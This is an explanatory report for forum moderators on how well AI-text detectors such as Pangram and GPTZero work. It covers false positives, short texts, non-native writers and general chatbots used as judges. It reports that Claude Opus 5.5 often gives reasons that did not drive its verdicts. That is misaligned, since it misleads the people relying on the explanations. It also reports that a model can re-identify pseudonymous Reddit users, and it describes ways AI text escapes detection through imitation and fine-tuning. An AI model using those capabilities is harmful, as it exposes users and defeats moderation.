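If the classifier gives a passage a 60% chance of being AI-assisted, 30% of being AI-generated and 10% of being human, the score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A passage with a 60% chance of being AI-generated and a 40% chance of being human also scores 0.6. The first is probably a person's text with AI edits, while the second is either entirely AI text or entirely human text. According to the model card, the score is not the probability that the label is correct.

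The confidence level (high, medium or low) shows how strongly the model's estimates favour one set of labels over the others. It is not a calibrated probability either, so high confidence does not correspond to a known chance of being right, such as 95%.

Ronacher (2026) observes in *Interpreting Pangram* that people who write with a chatbot's help often get a "100% AI" result for posts that feel like their own. The result can still be correct, because the label covers a person's draft that a chatbot has largely rewritten as well as text that a chatbot produced from a one-line request.

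### Texts outside its scope

Pangram 4 requires at least 50 words, down from 75 in Pangram 3.1. DeBoer objects that if 50 words are too few for a reliable result, a detector should reject texts that short or at least display its low confidence prominently.

Length is only one of the limits. According to Utomo, the model card describes Pangram 4 as a tool for prose in complete sentences, and lists several kinds of text that are outside its main scope or more prone to errors:

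- short conversational replies and answers that give a single fact
- source code
- instructions and technical manuals
- templated or automated writing
- tables of contents and reference sections
- text that consists mostly of mathematical notation

This list includes much of what people post on forums. Stack Overflow answers typically combine code with instructions, and many Reddit comments are short conversational replies, a good number of them under 50 words. Pangram is better suited to the long posts on LessWrong or the EA Forum, though even these may include equations or a list of references. The company recommends removing headers, footers and other formatting before checking a text.

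Pangram 3.1 ignored capital letters and spacing, so putting a chatbot's reply in lower case before posting it would not have changed the result.

### The company's own error rates

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives results from the company's own tests. Pangram 4 flagged 41 of 1 million English web texts that the company counted as human, a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000. It missed 1,766 of 519,993 English texts from 26 language models, a false negative rate of 0.34%, compared with about 2% for the previous version. A verdict of "Mixed" on a fully human or fully AI text counted as an error.

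Other researchers' results are consistent with the company's false positive rate for web pages, 0.0041%. At that rate, Pangram 4 would wrongly flag about one of the 20,100 old pages that Visokay and colleagues checked, and it flagged two. The company's false negative rate looks too low. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 missed about 3% of fully AI-generated texts, roughly nine times the company's figure for Pangram 4. One likely reason is that the AI texts in the company's tests resemble its training texts.

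Error rates also vary by language. The company reports that Pangram 4 missed 5.3% of AI texts in Urdu and 0.28% in Czech. Visokay and colleagues found that it missed 29% of AI texts on a benchmark of languages other than English.

The error rates of earlier versions varied widely with the type of text. Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged 3.5% of 12,769 human poems but 0.03% of 62,971 academic texts. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 reduced the rate for poems to 0.49%. It missed 1.5% of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask chatbots questions and compare the answers, but almost no AI-generated academic writing. The Chatbot Arena replies are probably the most similar of the company's test sets to what a forum user would paste into a thread.

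### Asking a general model

In May 2026, readers mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story it had published. The magazine was responding to an accusation that the story was AI-generated. The readers' scepticism was reasonable, because earlier research had found that general models were worse than trained detectors at detecting AI-generated text and tended to favour one answer regardless of the text.

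The best models have since caught up, as Desai and colleagues showed in December 2026. They gave each model a single document and the same prompt, with no examples of human or AI writing and no web access. They asked it to judge who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model had to list its observations, quote supporting passages and name the deciding factor, then estimate the share of the prose that AI had produced. An estimate of at least 50% counted as AI.

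The researchers tested 72 models from 13 companies and laboratories, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. They ran ten on the full collection and compared them on the 36,427 documents for which all ten returned an answer. On the full collection, Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram 4.1's detection rate of 97% for fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 trusted human texts and Pangram flagged none, a difference too small to rank them.

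Results on the 860-document sample varied greatly with the choice of model. The last column covers texts with human ideas and AI wording, including human texts that an AI had lightly edited.

| Detector | Human texts labelled human | Fully AI texts labelled AI | Human ideas in AI prose, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
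| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |

A moderator who used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, would wrongly flag about one human text in seven. Older models did worse. GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Accuracy rose closely with the models' general ability. A moderator's bad experience with an earlier chatbot is therefore a poor guide to current ones, and a good result from one model does not mean a cheaper one will do as well.

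The researchers did not score Pangram on text that presents human ideas in AI prose, because they counted even the lightest AI edits as AI prose and Pangram Labs does not. The company measures the amount of editing by checking how many short word sequences from the original still have a close match in the edited version.

The detectors may have seen the public test collections during training, which is one reason to doubt these results. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that were published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

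Bradley Emi, the team member from Pangram Labs, is one of its founders, and co-author Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland also worked on the Pangram 4 technical report. The main result does not favour the company, since other companies' models did the job as well for less money. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram 4.1 cost $376. Pangram charges 5 cents per 100 words, and these documents averaged 751 words. The gap would be much smaller for a 100-word comment, because a general model still has to process the full prompt and write out its reasons. A forum with 10,000 such comments a day would pay Pangram $500 a day to check them all.

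Unlike Pangram, general models also explain their verdicts. This could help a moderator who has to justify a decision to a user, and asking the models for observations before a verdict made them more accurate. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones. About one in ten of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited an early date mentioned in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. This is weak evidence, since anyone can ask a chatbot to rewrite an old post. When Opus 5.5 used this argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

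The researchers then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The date therefore rarely decided the verdict, even when the model's explanation included it as a reason. Moderators can use an explanation as a list of passages to check, but not as a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict.

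The same models can also threaten the pseudonymity that many forums depend on. Given the text of a single comment, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit username for 31% of recent comments, and for 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

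## False positives: how often human writing is flagged, and whose

Pangram Labs reports that Pangram 4 wrongly flags about one human web text in 24,000. Academics and teachers have run their own tests, mostly on writing from before ChatGPT. Pangram made few mistakes in nearly all of them, unless the tester counted "mixed" verdicts as accusations. Free detectors usually did much worse.

### The University of Chicago audit

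Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. Three of the detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, are commercial products, and the fourth was a free classifier trained on output from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Jabarian and Imas also had four chatbots write a counterpart to every human passage so that they could count misses as well as false positives. The table gives the share of human passages that each commercial detector flagged.

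| Kind of text | Passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 1.0% | 0.26% |
| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 1.0% | 2.18% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 2.38% | 1.7% |

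The free classifier flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the kind of text. Each commercial detector had its highest error rate on one of the two kinds of review, the texts closest in length to forum comments. These are small numbers, though. Pangram's 0.5% on Amazon reviews amounts to one review in 200.

The rates also depend on thresholds that a moderator could not have chosen. For each detector and each kind of text, Jabarian and Imas used the threshold that best separated the human passages from the AI ones, which requires already knowing which are which. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels. With a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. Pangram's result is still consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.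 Originality.ai's rate was low, but it missed between 16% and 37% of the passages from three of the four chatbots.

About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words. Among these, Pangram flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Originality.ai would not score some of them. Each percentage represents only a few texts, but the results support Pangram Labs' later decision to require at least 50 words.

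### Choosing an acceptable error rate first

A score of 0.5 means something different on every detector, so comparing detectors at the same threshold is not very informative. Jabarian and Imas propose starting from a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate an organisation will accept. The organisation adjusts each detector's threshold on text known to be written by humans until the false positive rate is within the cap, then compares how much AI text each detector misses.

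Suppose a forum has 2,000 posts from 2021 and caps wrong flags at 0.5%, or 10 posts. A moderator runs a detector on all 2,000 and finds that the eleventh-highest score is 0.62. A threshold just above 0.62 flags 10 posts and meets the cap. If another detector gives many human posts high scores, its eleventh-highest score might be 0.97. That detector would need a much stricter threshold, so it would probably miss more AI posts.

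In the audit, Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap on false positives without missing much more AI text. Even at the strictest cap, 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the AI passages from most of the chatbots. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly at that cap and much better at 1%. The free classifier missed most AI passages at any cap.

A detector meets the strictest cap, 0.01%, only if it flags none of the 1,992 human passages, because 0.01% of them is a fifth of a passage. But 1,992 passages are too few to show that the true rate is below 0.01%. To be reasonably sure of that, a forum would need to run the detector on about 30,000 old posts without a single flag.

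Jabarian and Imas expect detectors' performance to change as chatbots and users adapt. They recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that organisations can reset their thresholds.

### Two Pangrams and 20,100 old web pages

In the largest independent test of Pangram 4's false positives, by Visokay and colleagues, the detector flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from 2019 to 2021, or 0.01%. They drew 670 pages at random from each of 30 snapshots of the web, cut every page off at 750 words, and counted "mixed" verdicts as flags. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%.

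They ran the free model that Pangram Labs has released on the same pages, and it flagged 1,593 of them, or 7.9%. These were almost certainly errors, because Pangram 4 found no AI-generated or AI-assisted passages in any of them. The free model wrongly flagged about 800 times as many pages as Pangram 4 did, so a forum that installs it should not expect the error rates that the company advertises for the paid version.

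Requiring two detectors of different kinds to agree can remove many of these errors, but it also lets through any AI text that either one misses. On 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from the same years, the free Pangram model alone wrongly flagged roughly one page in ten. Both it and Binoculars, the predictability test, flagged 5,278 pages, or 0.3%, which is close to the figure of about 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated.

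### When "mixed" counts as a flag

GPTZero and Pangram both have a "mixed" label. Whether a forum treats that label as evidence of AI use can matter more than which of the two it picks.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each included at least five essays, usually of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human. They ran Pangram 3.1 and GPTZero on them, and found these false positive rates:

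| Year | Pangram, "AI" only | Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Pangram flagged about one in 1,000 of the 2022 essays, or about one in 36 if "Mixed" results count as flags. Some of those flags may be correct, since a few applicants could have used earlier language models, but the researchers consider such use negligible.

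Pangram 4 may give fewer false "Mixed" verdicts, since it flagged almost none of the old web pages. But polished personal essays may also be harder to judge than web pages, and nobody has published a test of Pangram 4 on the same essays.

Reagle (2026), in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, found no such problem with coursework. Reagle sampled responses to course readings that students in his digital communication class had posted on their wiki pages each semester since 2019. Pangram labelled all 278 sampled responses from before ChatGPT's release as human. At the rate found for the admissions essays, it would have been expected to flag between four and eight. Reagle probably used a newer version of Pangram than the admissions study did, and reading responses are probably less polished than application essays. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be about 1%.

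Material around a text can also cause errors. Before the main analysis, Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and copies of the essay questions from the applicants' files. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays from all six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A signature, quoted question or template in a forum post could cause the same problem, so moderators should paste in only the words the user wrote.

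### People writing in a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against people who learned English as a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that detectors labelled these writers' text as AI more often than native speakers' text. Later researchers found similar errors in academic writing. Researchers link these errors to simpler sentences, more repetition and a limited vocabulary.

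Comparing two groups of writers can mislead, because the groups may also differ in subject, purpose and education. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same text. It uses 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, obtained from the editing company Wordvice, and the versions corrected by the company's native-speaking editors. About half of the manuscripts were academic papers, and over a third were application documents.

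The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. They measured false positives on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
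| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Much of the range from 0% to 100% may come from how the researchers set the detectors. They converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without first adjusting the threshold on human text. A detector that flags every manuscript at that setting has a badly placed threshold and may work better with another. The collection contained no manuscripts known to be AI-generated, so Binoculars' 0.0% does not indicate how much AI text it would catch. The collection also contained no manuscripts by native speakers, so the study cannot show whether they would have been flagged less often.

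Comparing the manuscripts before and after editing is more informative. The median editor added and deleted text equal to 17.5% of the original. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the manuscripts, while MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged fewer. Park and colleagues suggest that professional editing makes wording more predictable to a language model, which may be why scores rose on the simplest predictability tests, such as Log-rank. The effects on newer tests, which include Fast-DetectGPT, were weaker and mixed. Trained classifiers respond to other patterns, which may explain why scores fell on some of them.

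Scores changed more when an editor had changed more of the text. MAGE's average score fell by about 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how scores changed. The paper also gives two different figures for the drop in MAGE's false positive rate, 9 points and 13. One of the three researchers also works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited writing.

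Having a friend correct a forum post could therefore raise or lower the chance of a false flag, depending on the detector. The researchers tested no commercial detectors, so their results don't show which would happen with Pangram or GPTZero.

The evidence on how often Pangram wrongly flags non-native English is encouraging but limited. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes version 3.3 as having a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth cites a test by researchers in Brussels, who submitted 40 master's theses by non-native speakers from before 2019 to Pangram and found that it flagged none. With only 40 theses, the true false positive rate could be as high as 7%.

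A dispute in October 2026 prompted a somewhat larger test. Timi Olagunju argued in the *Pan African Review* that detectors are biased against African writers, whose schooling encourages careful, formal English. Pangram labelled the article 100% AI-generated. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that a blogger known as Cremieux then ran 150 of the magazine's pre-2024 articles through Pangram. It flagged none of them, while flags became common in 2025 and 2026. If African writers' formal English were the trigger, Pangram should have flagged the older articles too. The test does not prove that Olagunju used a chatbot, and the true false positive rate on such writing could still be as high as 2%.

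Isley and colleagues tested directly for the 2023 bias and found that false positives were no more common among international applicants, or among applicants who had submitted English test scores. Their main detector was GPTZero, so this result supports Pangram only indirectly. None of these tests covers machine translation, which is a separate risk with Pangram.

### Whether the same people are flagged repeatedly

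A detector can have a low false positive rate overall but a high one for a few people. Liam Dugan, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on AI detection, told Requarth that most people may never be wrongly flagged, while others are flagged disproportionately often because they happen to write like AI. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 of 100,000 human posts, a rate of 0.01%. If all 10 belong to one member who has written 200 posts, the rate for that member is 5%.

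The admissions essays allow a rough check. In 2022, Pangram wrongly labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "Mixed". If these errors fell at random, and every applicant submitted five essays, the share of applicants with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵ ≈ 13.2%

If the errors instead fell on a small group whose every essay was flagged, only 2.8% of applicants would have a flagged essay. The actual figure was 11.9%, which is much closer to the first case. In 2020 and 2021 it was only slightly below what chance would produce. These errors were therefore mostly spread across applicants. This check covers similar people writing similar essays, and could not detect a rare style that one writer in a thousand has.

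Most tests are poorly suited to finding such writers because they include only one or a few texts per person. Epoch AI's 495 human passages came from only 99 authors, so they are not fully independent, as Epoch AI notes.

Certain kinds of writing may be at higher risk, as poems were with Pangram 3.1. In *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa reports an extreme case: he ran Herman Melville's 1851 novel through Pangram in blocks, and Pangram flagged 44% of the text as AI. This conflicts with the Chicago audit, in which Pangram flagged none of 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000. The audit is better evidence about novels in general because it used many books and a documented method. A single book could still give unusual results, especially since Pangram's verdict on a passage can change with where the user cuts it.

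Individual complaints are harder to assess, because an outsider usually cannot tell which writers are telling the truth. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, says she lost a possible job after several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. DeBoer tells a similar story about a section of an old essay. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winner under review after a detector flagged nearly all of the story, and the author denies using AI. Such cases show how a false positive could harm a writer, but not how often one happens.

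### Who pays for the tests, and what they leave out

Tim Requarth, a journalist who teaches at New York University, makes the most detailed case against trusting the published evidence. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (2026), he objects that Pangram's staff help produce the research that promotes their product. Four of them co-wrote a University of Maryland study that used Pangram to scan American newspapers and concluded that about 9% of articles contained AI-generated text. Major newspapers and magazines covered the study, and Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, urged publishers to police AI content. Spero also posted Pangram's verdicts on named journalists, although the company's 2024 technical report advised against relying on a verdict alone in cases of suspected cheating.

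Company research and outside research are hard to separate. Pangram advertises on its *AI Detector* page that "third party researchers", including some at the University of Maryland and the University of Chicago, have shown its detector to be the most accurate. The page links to a Maryland paper by three researchers, all of whom later wrote the newspaper study with Pangram's founders.

Isley and colleagues had a milder conflict of interest, because GPTZero gave them free use of the detector they used for their main results. They still published figures that favoured its competitor, Pangram. When they counted only "AI" labels and averaged over the three years, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants even at high confidence, and Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3%.

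Several tests without these problems still found few false positives. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest, and their university and a Google research programme funded their work. Visokay and colleagues all work or study at universities, and Reagle spent around $30 on the scans. Requarth changed position after rereading the research and calling independent computer scientists, and wrote in a correction on 17 April 2026 that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even in short passages. Requarth still objected that company error rates may not hold in everyday use.

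Requarth writes that James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* used Pangram's website to recheck three opinion pieces that the newspaper study had marked as AI-generated or mixed. All three verdicts differed from those in the study's database, and one piece listed there as "mixed" was now rated 100% human. Pangram may have changed its model between the two scans, or the text may have differed slightly. A moderator who rechecks an old accusation may also get a different result.

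Requarth later compared the published tests to clinical trials, which measure how a drug works under controlled conditions. Regulators also require drug makers to report harm after a drug goes on sale. The newsletter platform Substack now shows Pangram's verdicts to readers and lets writers dispute them, but Requarth knew of no plan by either company to estimate the overall error rate in actual use. The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* argues that a mostly reliable detector may in some ways be more dangerous than a broken one, because it can end careers and still makes mistakes.

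The larger gap is that few tests included forum posts. Half of the human passages in the Chicago audit were excerpts from novels, the admissions essays had at least 250 words, and the web pages had at least 500 characters. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sampled 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark that mixes Reddit posts with news articles, Wikipedia pages and research abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%, but only some of the texts came from Reddit.

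Tests on old writing miss any change in people's style since 2022, and they may also overlap with Pangram's training data. Pangram Labs trained its first classifier on human documents from 2021 or earlier, and most researchers take their control text from the same period. If the training data included some of the test pages, labelled as human, Pangram would be unlikely to flag them, and its measured false positive rate would be too low.

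A forum could partly fill this gap by running Pangram on its own archive. Checking 3,000 comments of 100 words from 2021 would cost $150 at Pangram's standard price. If Pangram flagged none of them, the forum could be fairly confident that the false positive rate for that kind of comment was below 0.1%. Comments from a members-only section would be a better test, because Pangram is less likely to have trained on them.

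## Missed AI text: short comments, new models, imitation and rewriting

A forum that sets a strict threshold to avoid wrongly flagging human writers also lets more AI text through. Current commercial detectors miss very little when a chatbot writes several hundred words from a plain request and the detector was trained on that chatbot's output. Many forum posts don't meet those conditions, most often because they are short.

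### How evidence adds up with length

Style shows through repetition, so a detector has less to go on in a short comment, and a simple calculation shows how much less.

Suppose a detector gives every word a score, and the average score of a chatbot's words is 0.15 standard deviations above the average for people's words. Over a comment of n words, the gap between the total scores is n times as large as for one word. The random variation in the total grows only by √n, because high and low scores partly cancel out. Dividing the gap by the variation gives the separation between AI and human comments, in standard deviations:

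separation = 0.15n / √n = 0.15 × √n

For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. The catch rate, the share of AI comments that score above the threshold, is then

catch rate = Φ(0.15 × √n − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, 3.09 replaces 2.33.

| Words | Separation | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
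|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 20% | 6% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 75% | 46% |

As with watermarks, doubling the separation takes four times as much text. This detector would need about 450 words to catch 80% of AI comments at the 1% false-positive rate.

The calculation treats words as independent, which they are not. Once a chatbot has written "not only", the "but also" that follows adds little evidence. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) notes that assuming independence makes the test easier than it is with real text. Janga and Zhan (2026) correct for this in *How Short Is Too Short?* If the scores of neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.3, a text contains only about 54% as much evidence as its word count suggests, so the length needed rises from 450 words to about 830.

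Real detectors can also do better than the example, because a trained classifier learns from phrasing and sentence structure as well as single words. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained small classifiers to tell single sentences in scientific abstracts from AI rewrites of them. When the training and test sentences came from the same model, accuracy was almost always above 89%. But a forum that used such a classifier on single sentences would either make many false accusations or miss many AI sentences. If its scores follow bell curves, a classifier with 89% accuracy catches only about 55% of AI sentences at a 1% false positive rate.

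### Measured results on short text

Janga and Zhan measured the effect with Binoculars and two simpler predictability tests. They used Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews, plus AI passages on the same topics from two small open models, and cut all the texts to fixed lengths. They set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. The middle column of the table shows what the square-root rule predicts for shorter lengths, based on the Binoculars result at 200 tokens.

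| Tokens | Binoculars, caught | Binoculars, predicted by the square-root rule | Log-likelihood test, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| 50 | 22% | 24% | 10% |
| 100 | 29% | 38% | 21% |
| 200 | 59% | (starting point) | 36% |

The rule fits Binoculars well at 10 and 50 tokens but is too optimistic at 100. The 200-token set contained few news stories, which may explain part of that gap. The log-likelihood test, essentially a perplexity test, flagged a slightly larger share of human passages than of AI ones at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text.

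The kind of writing also mattered. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 85% of the AI product reviews but 34% of the AI encyclopedia text.

Other research detectors show the same decline. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) shortened student essays in steps from about 300 words to 50. All four detectors they tested got worse, with a trained classifier declining the least.

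Commercial detectors are stronger. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's errors rose only slightly on short passages. In the *Synthetic Sources?* check, Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 AI texts, though only some were Reddit posts. That result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.5%.

Pangram's miss rate on comments of 50 to 75 words, which it has accepted since February 2026, is less clear. In the company's announcement, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, Thai (2026) reported 17% fewer misses on short social media posts than with the previous version, at the same false positive rate. This is a relative reduction, so if the old version missed 30% of such posts, the new one would miss about 25%. Thai also wrote that Pangram's catch rate for AI-generated code and mathematics was not yet high, which matters to programming forums.

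Researchers often leave short texts out. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes Pangram as working best on more than 100 words of complete sentences and excludes samples under 70 tokens.

### One threshold does not suit every length

Short length can raise false positives as well as misses. Many predictability tests average their scores over a text, and an average over 10 words varies much more than an average over 200, so more short human comments will cross the threshold for being flagged by chance. If the average human score stays the same, Janga and Zhan's formula implies that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human texts will flag about 12% of 50-token ones.

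Binoculars showed a similar pattern. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages, it flagged 17% of 50-token ones and 29% of 10-token ones. The log-likelihood test instead flagged fewer short passages, only 1% at 10 tokens. The opening words of any text, human or AI, are hard to predict, so that test scores very short passages as more human.

A forum can avoid both errors by comparing each new comment with old human comments of similar length. The chance that a human comment would score as high as the new one is at most

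p = (1 + number of old comments scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of old comments)

If a moderator has 999 comments of 40 to 60 words from 2021, and 4 of them score as high as the new comment, then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a forum with a 1% limit would flag the comment. In the Cincinnati researchers' simulations with 1,000 old texts and a 1% limit, the actual false positive rate was usually between 0.5% and 1.8%. The old comments must also be the same kind of text as the new ones. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all their 50-token passages, the log-likelihood test wrongly flagged 13% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

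They also recommend that a detector give no verdict at text lengths where it misses too much AI text. If a forum wanted a detector that catches at least half of AI text, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would qualify.

### Social media posts, one at a time and by account

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested detectors on messages much closer to forum comments. They collected 73,521 real messages, averaging 156 characters, from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Two open models wrote replies in the same threads, imitating the same users. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

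| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50 to 150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.781 |
| Best classifier trained on this data | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

The trained classifier scored very well on text from the same two models and channels it had learned from. On Fox8-23, a collection of posts by real AI-run Twitter accounts, its AUROC was only 0.714.

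Averaging the scores of all an account's posts greatly improved detection. On Fox8-23, one of the team's other classifiers rose from 0.720 for single posts to 0.989 for whole accounts, and about 20 posts per account were enough to reach 0.97. The square-root rule explains the gain, since twenty short posts hold about as much evidence as one long one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues more generally that as long as human and AI writing differ at all, a large enough sample will separate them.

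A moderator who suspects an account will therefore learn more from its history than from any single comment. However, the Fox8-23 accounts had given themselves away in their own posts, so they were probably careless and easier to catch. Averaging also works best on accounts that use a model for everything, and it will hide a chatbot reply that a member pastes in once a month.

### Imitating a particular writer

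Detectors also miss some longer AI passages. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on passages of about 500 words, long enough for all of them. It chose 99 well-known authors, 33 each from blogging, fiction and science, and took five passages that each had written before 2022. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote two passages per author. One imitated the author's style, using samples of the author's work, and the other answered a basic request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". That made 297 AI passages of each kind.

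The table shows the share that each detector missed. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss, because every passage was entirely AI-generated.

| Detector | Basic request | Imitation, all | Imitation, blogs | Imitation, fiction | Imitation, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

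All three detectors caught almost all the text written from a basic request, which is probably close to what a user gets by pasting a question into a chatbot. Imitation made AI text much harder to detect, mainly in science. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which may leave less room for a model's style to differ from a person's. Pangram and GPTZero caught about 95% of the imitated blog posts, the closest of the three genres to forum posts.

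The hardest model to detect varied by detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of those by each of the other two models, while Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5, missing 27% of its imitations. Pangram also missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages, but each model had only 33 passages of each type, so comparisons at that level are rough.

Imitations labelled "Mixed" count as misses here, and they make up 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and 6 of GPTZero's 32. A forum that treats "Mixed" as a reason to look closer would have missed 6% of the imitations with Pangram and 9% with GPTZero. It would not have flagged any human writing in this test, because neither detector labelled any of the 495 human passages "AI" or "Mixed". Originality.ai missed the most imitations and also flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. The test did not cover Pangram 4.

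Models can also learn a style through fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one kind of text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on tweets about 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit and abortion, because influence campaigns might use fine-tuned models to fake public support. Half the tweets were human and half were AI, so guessing would be right half the time. GPTZero was 94.5% accurate on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o and between 49% and 50% on tweets from the fine-tuned versions. Accuracy also fell, from 99.9% to 71.6%, for a classifier trained on tweets from the same model it was judging. Human readers were 54% accurate on the fine-tuned tweets.

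Even training on a closely related model did not help much. Classifiers trained on the ordinary models' tweets scored 50% to 56% on tweets from most of the fine-tuned models. These results are for short posts, 2024 models and a 2025 version of GPTZero. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit.

### Newly released models

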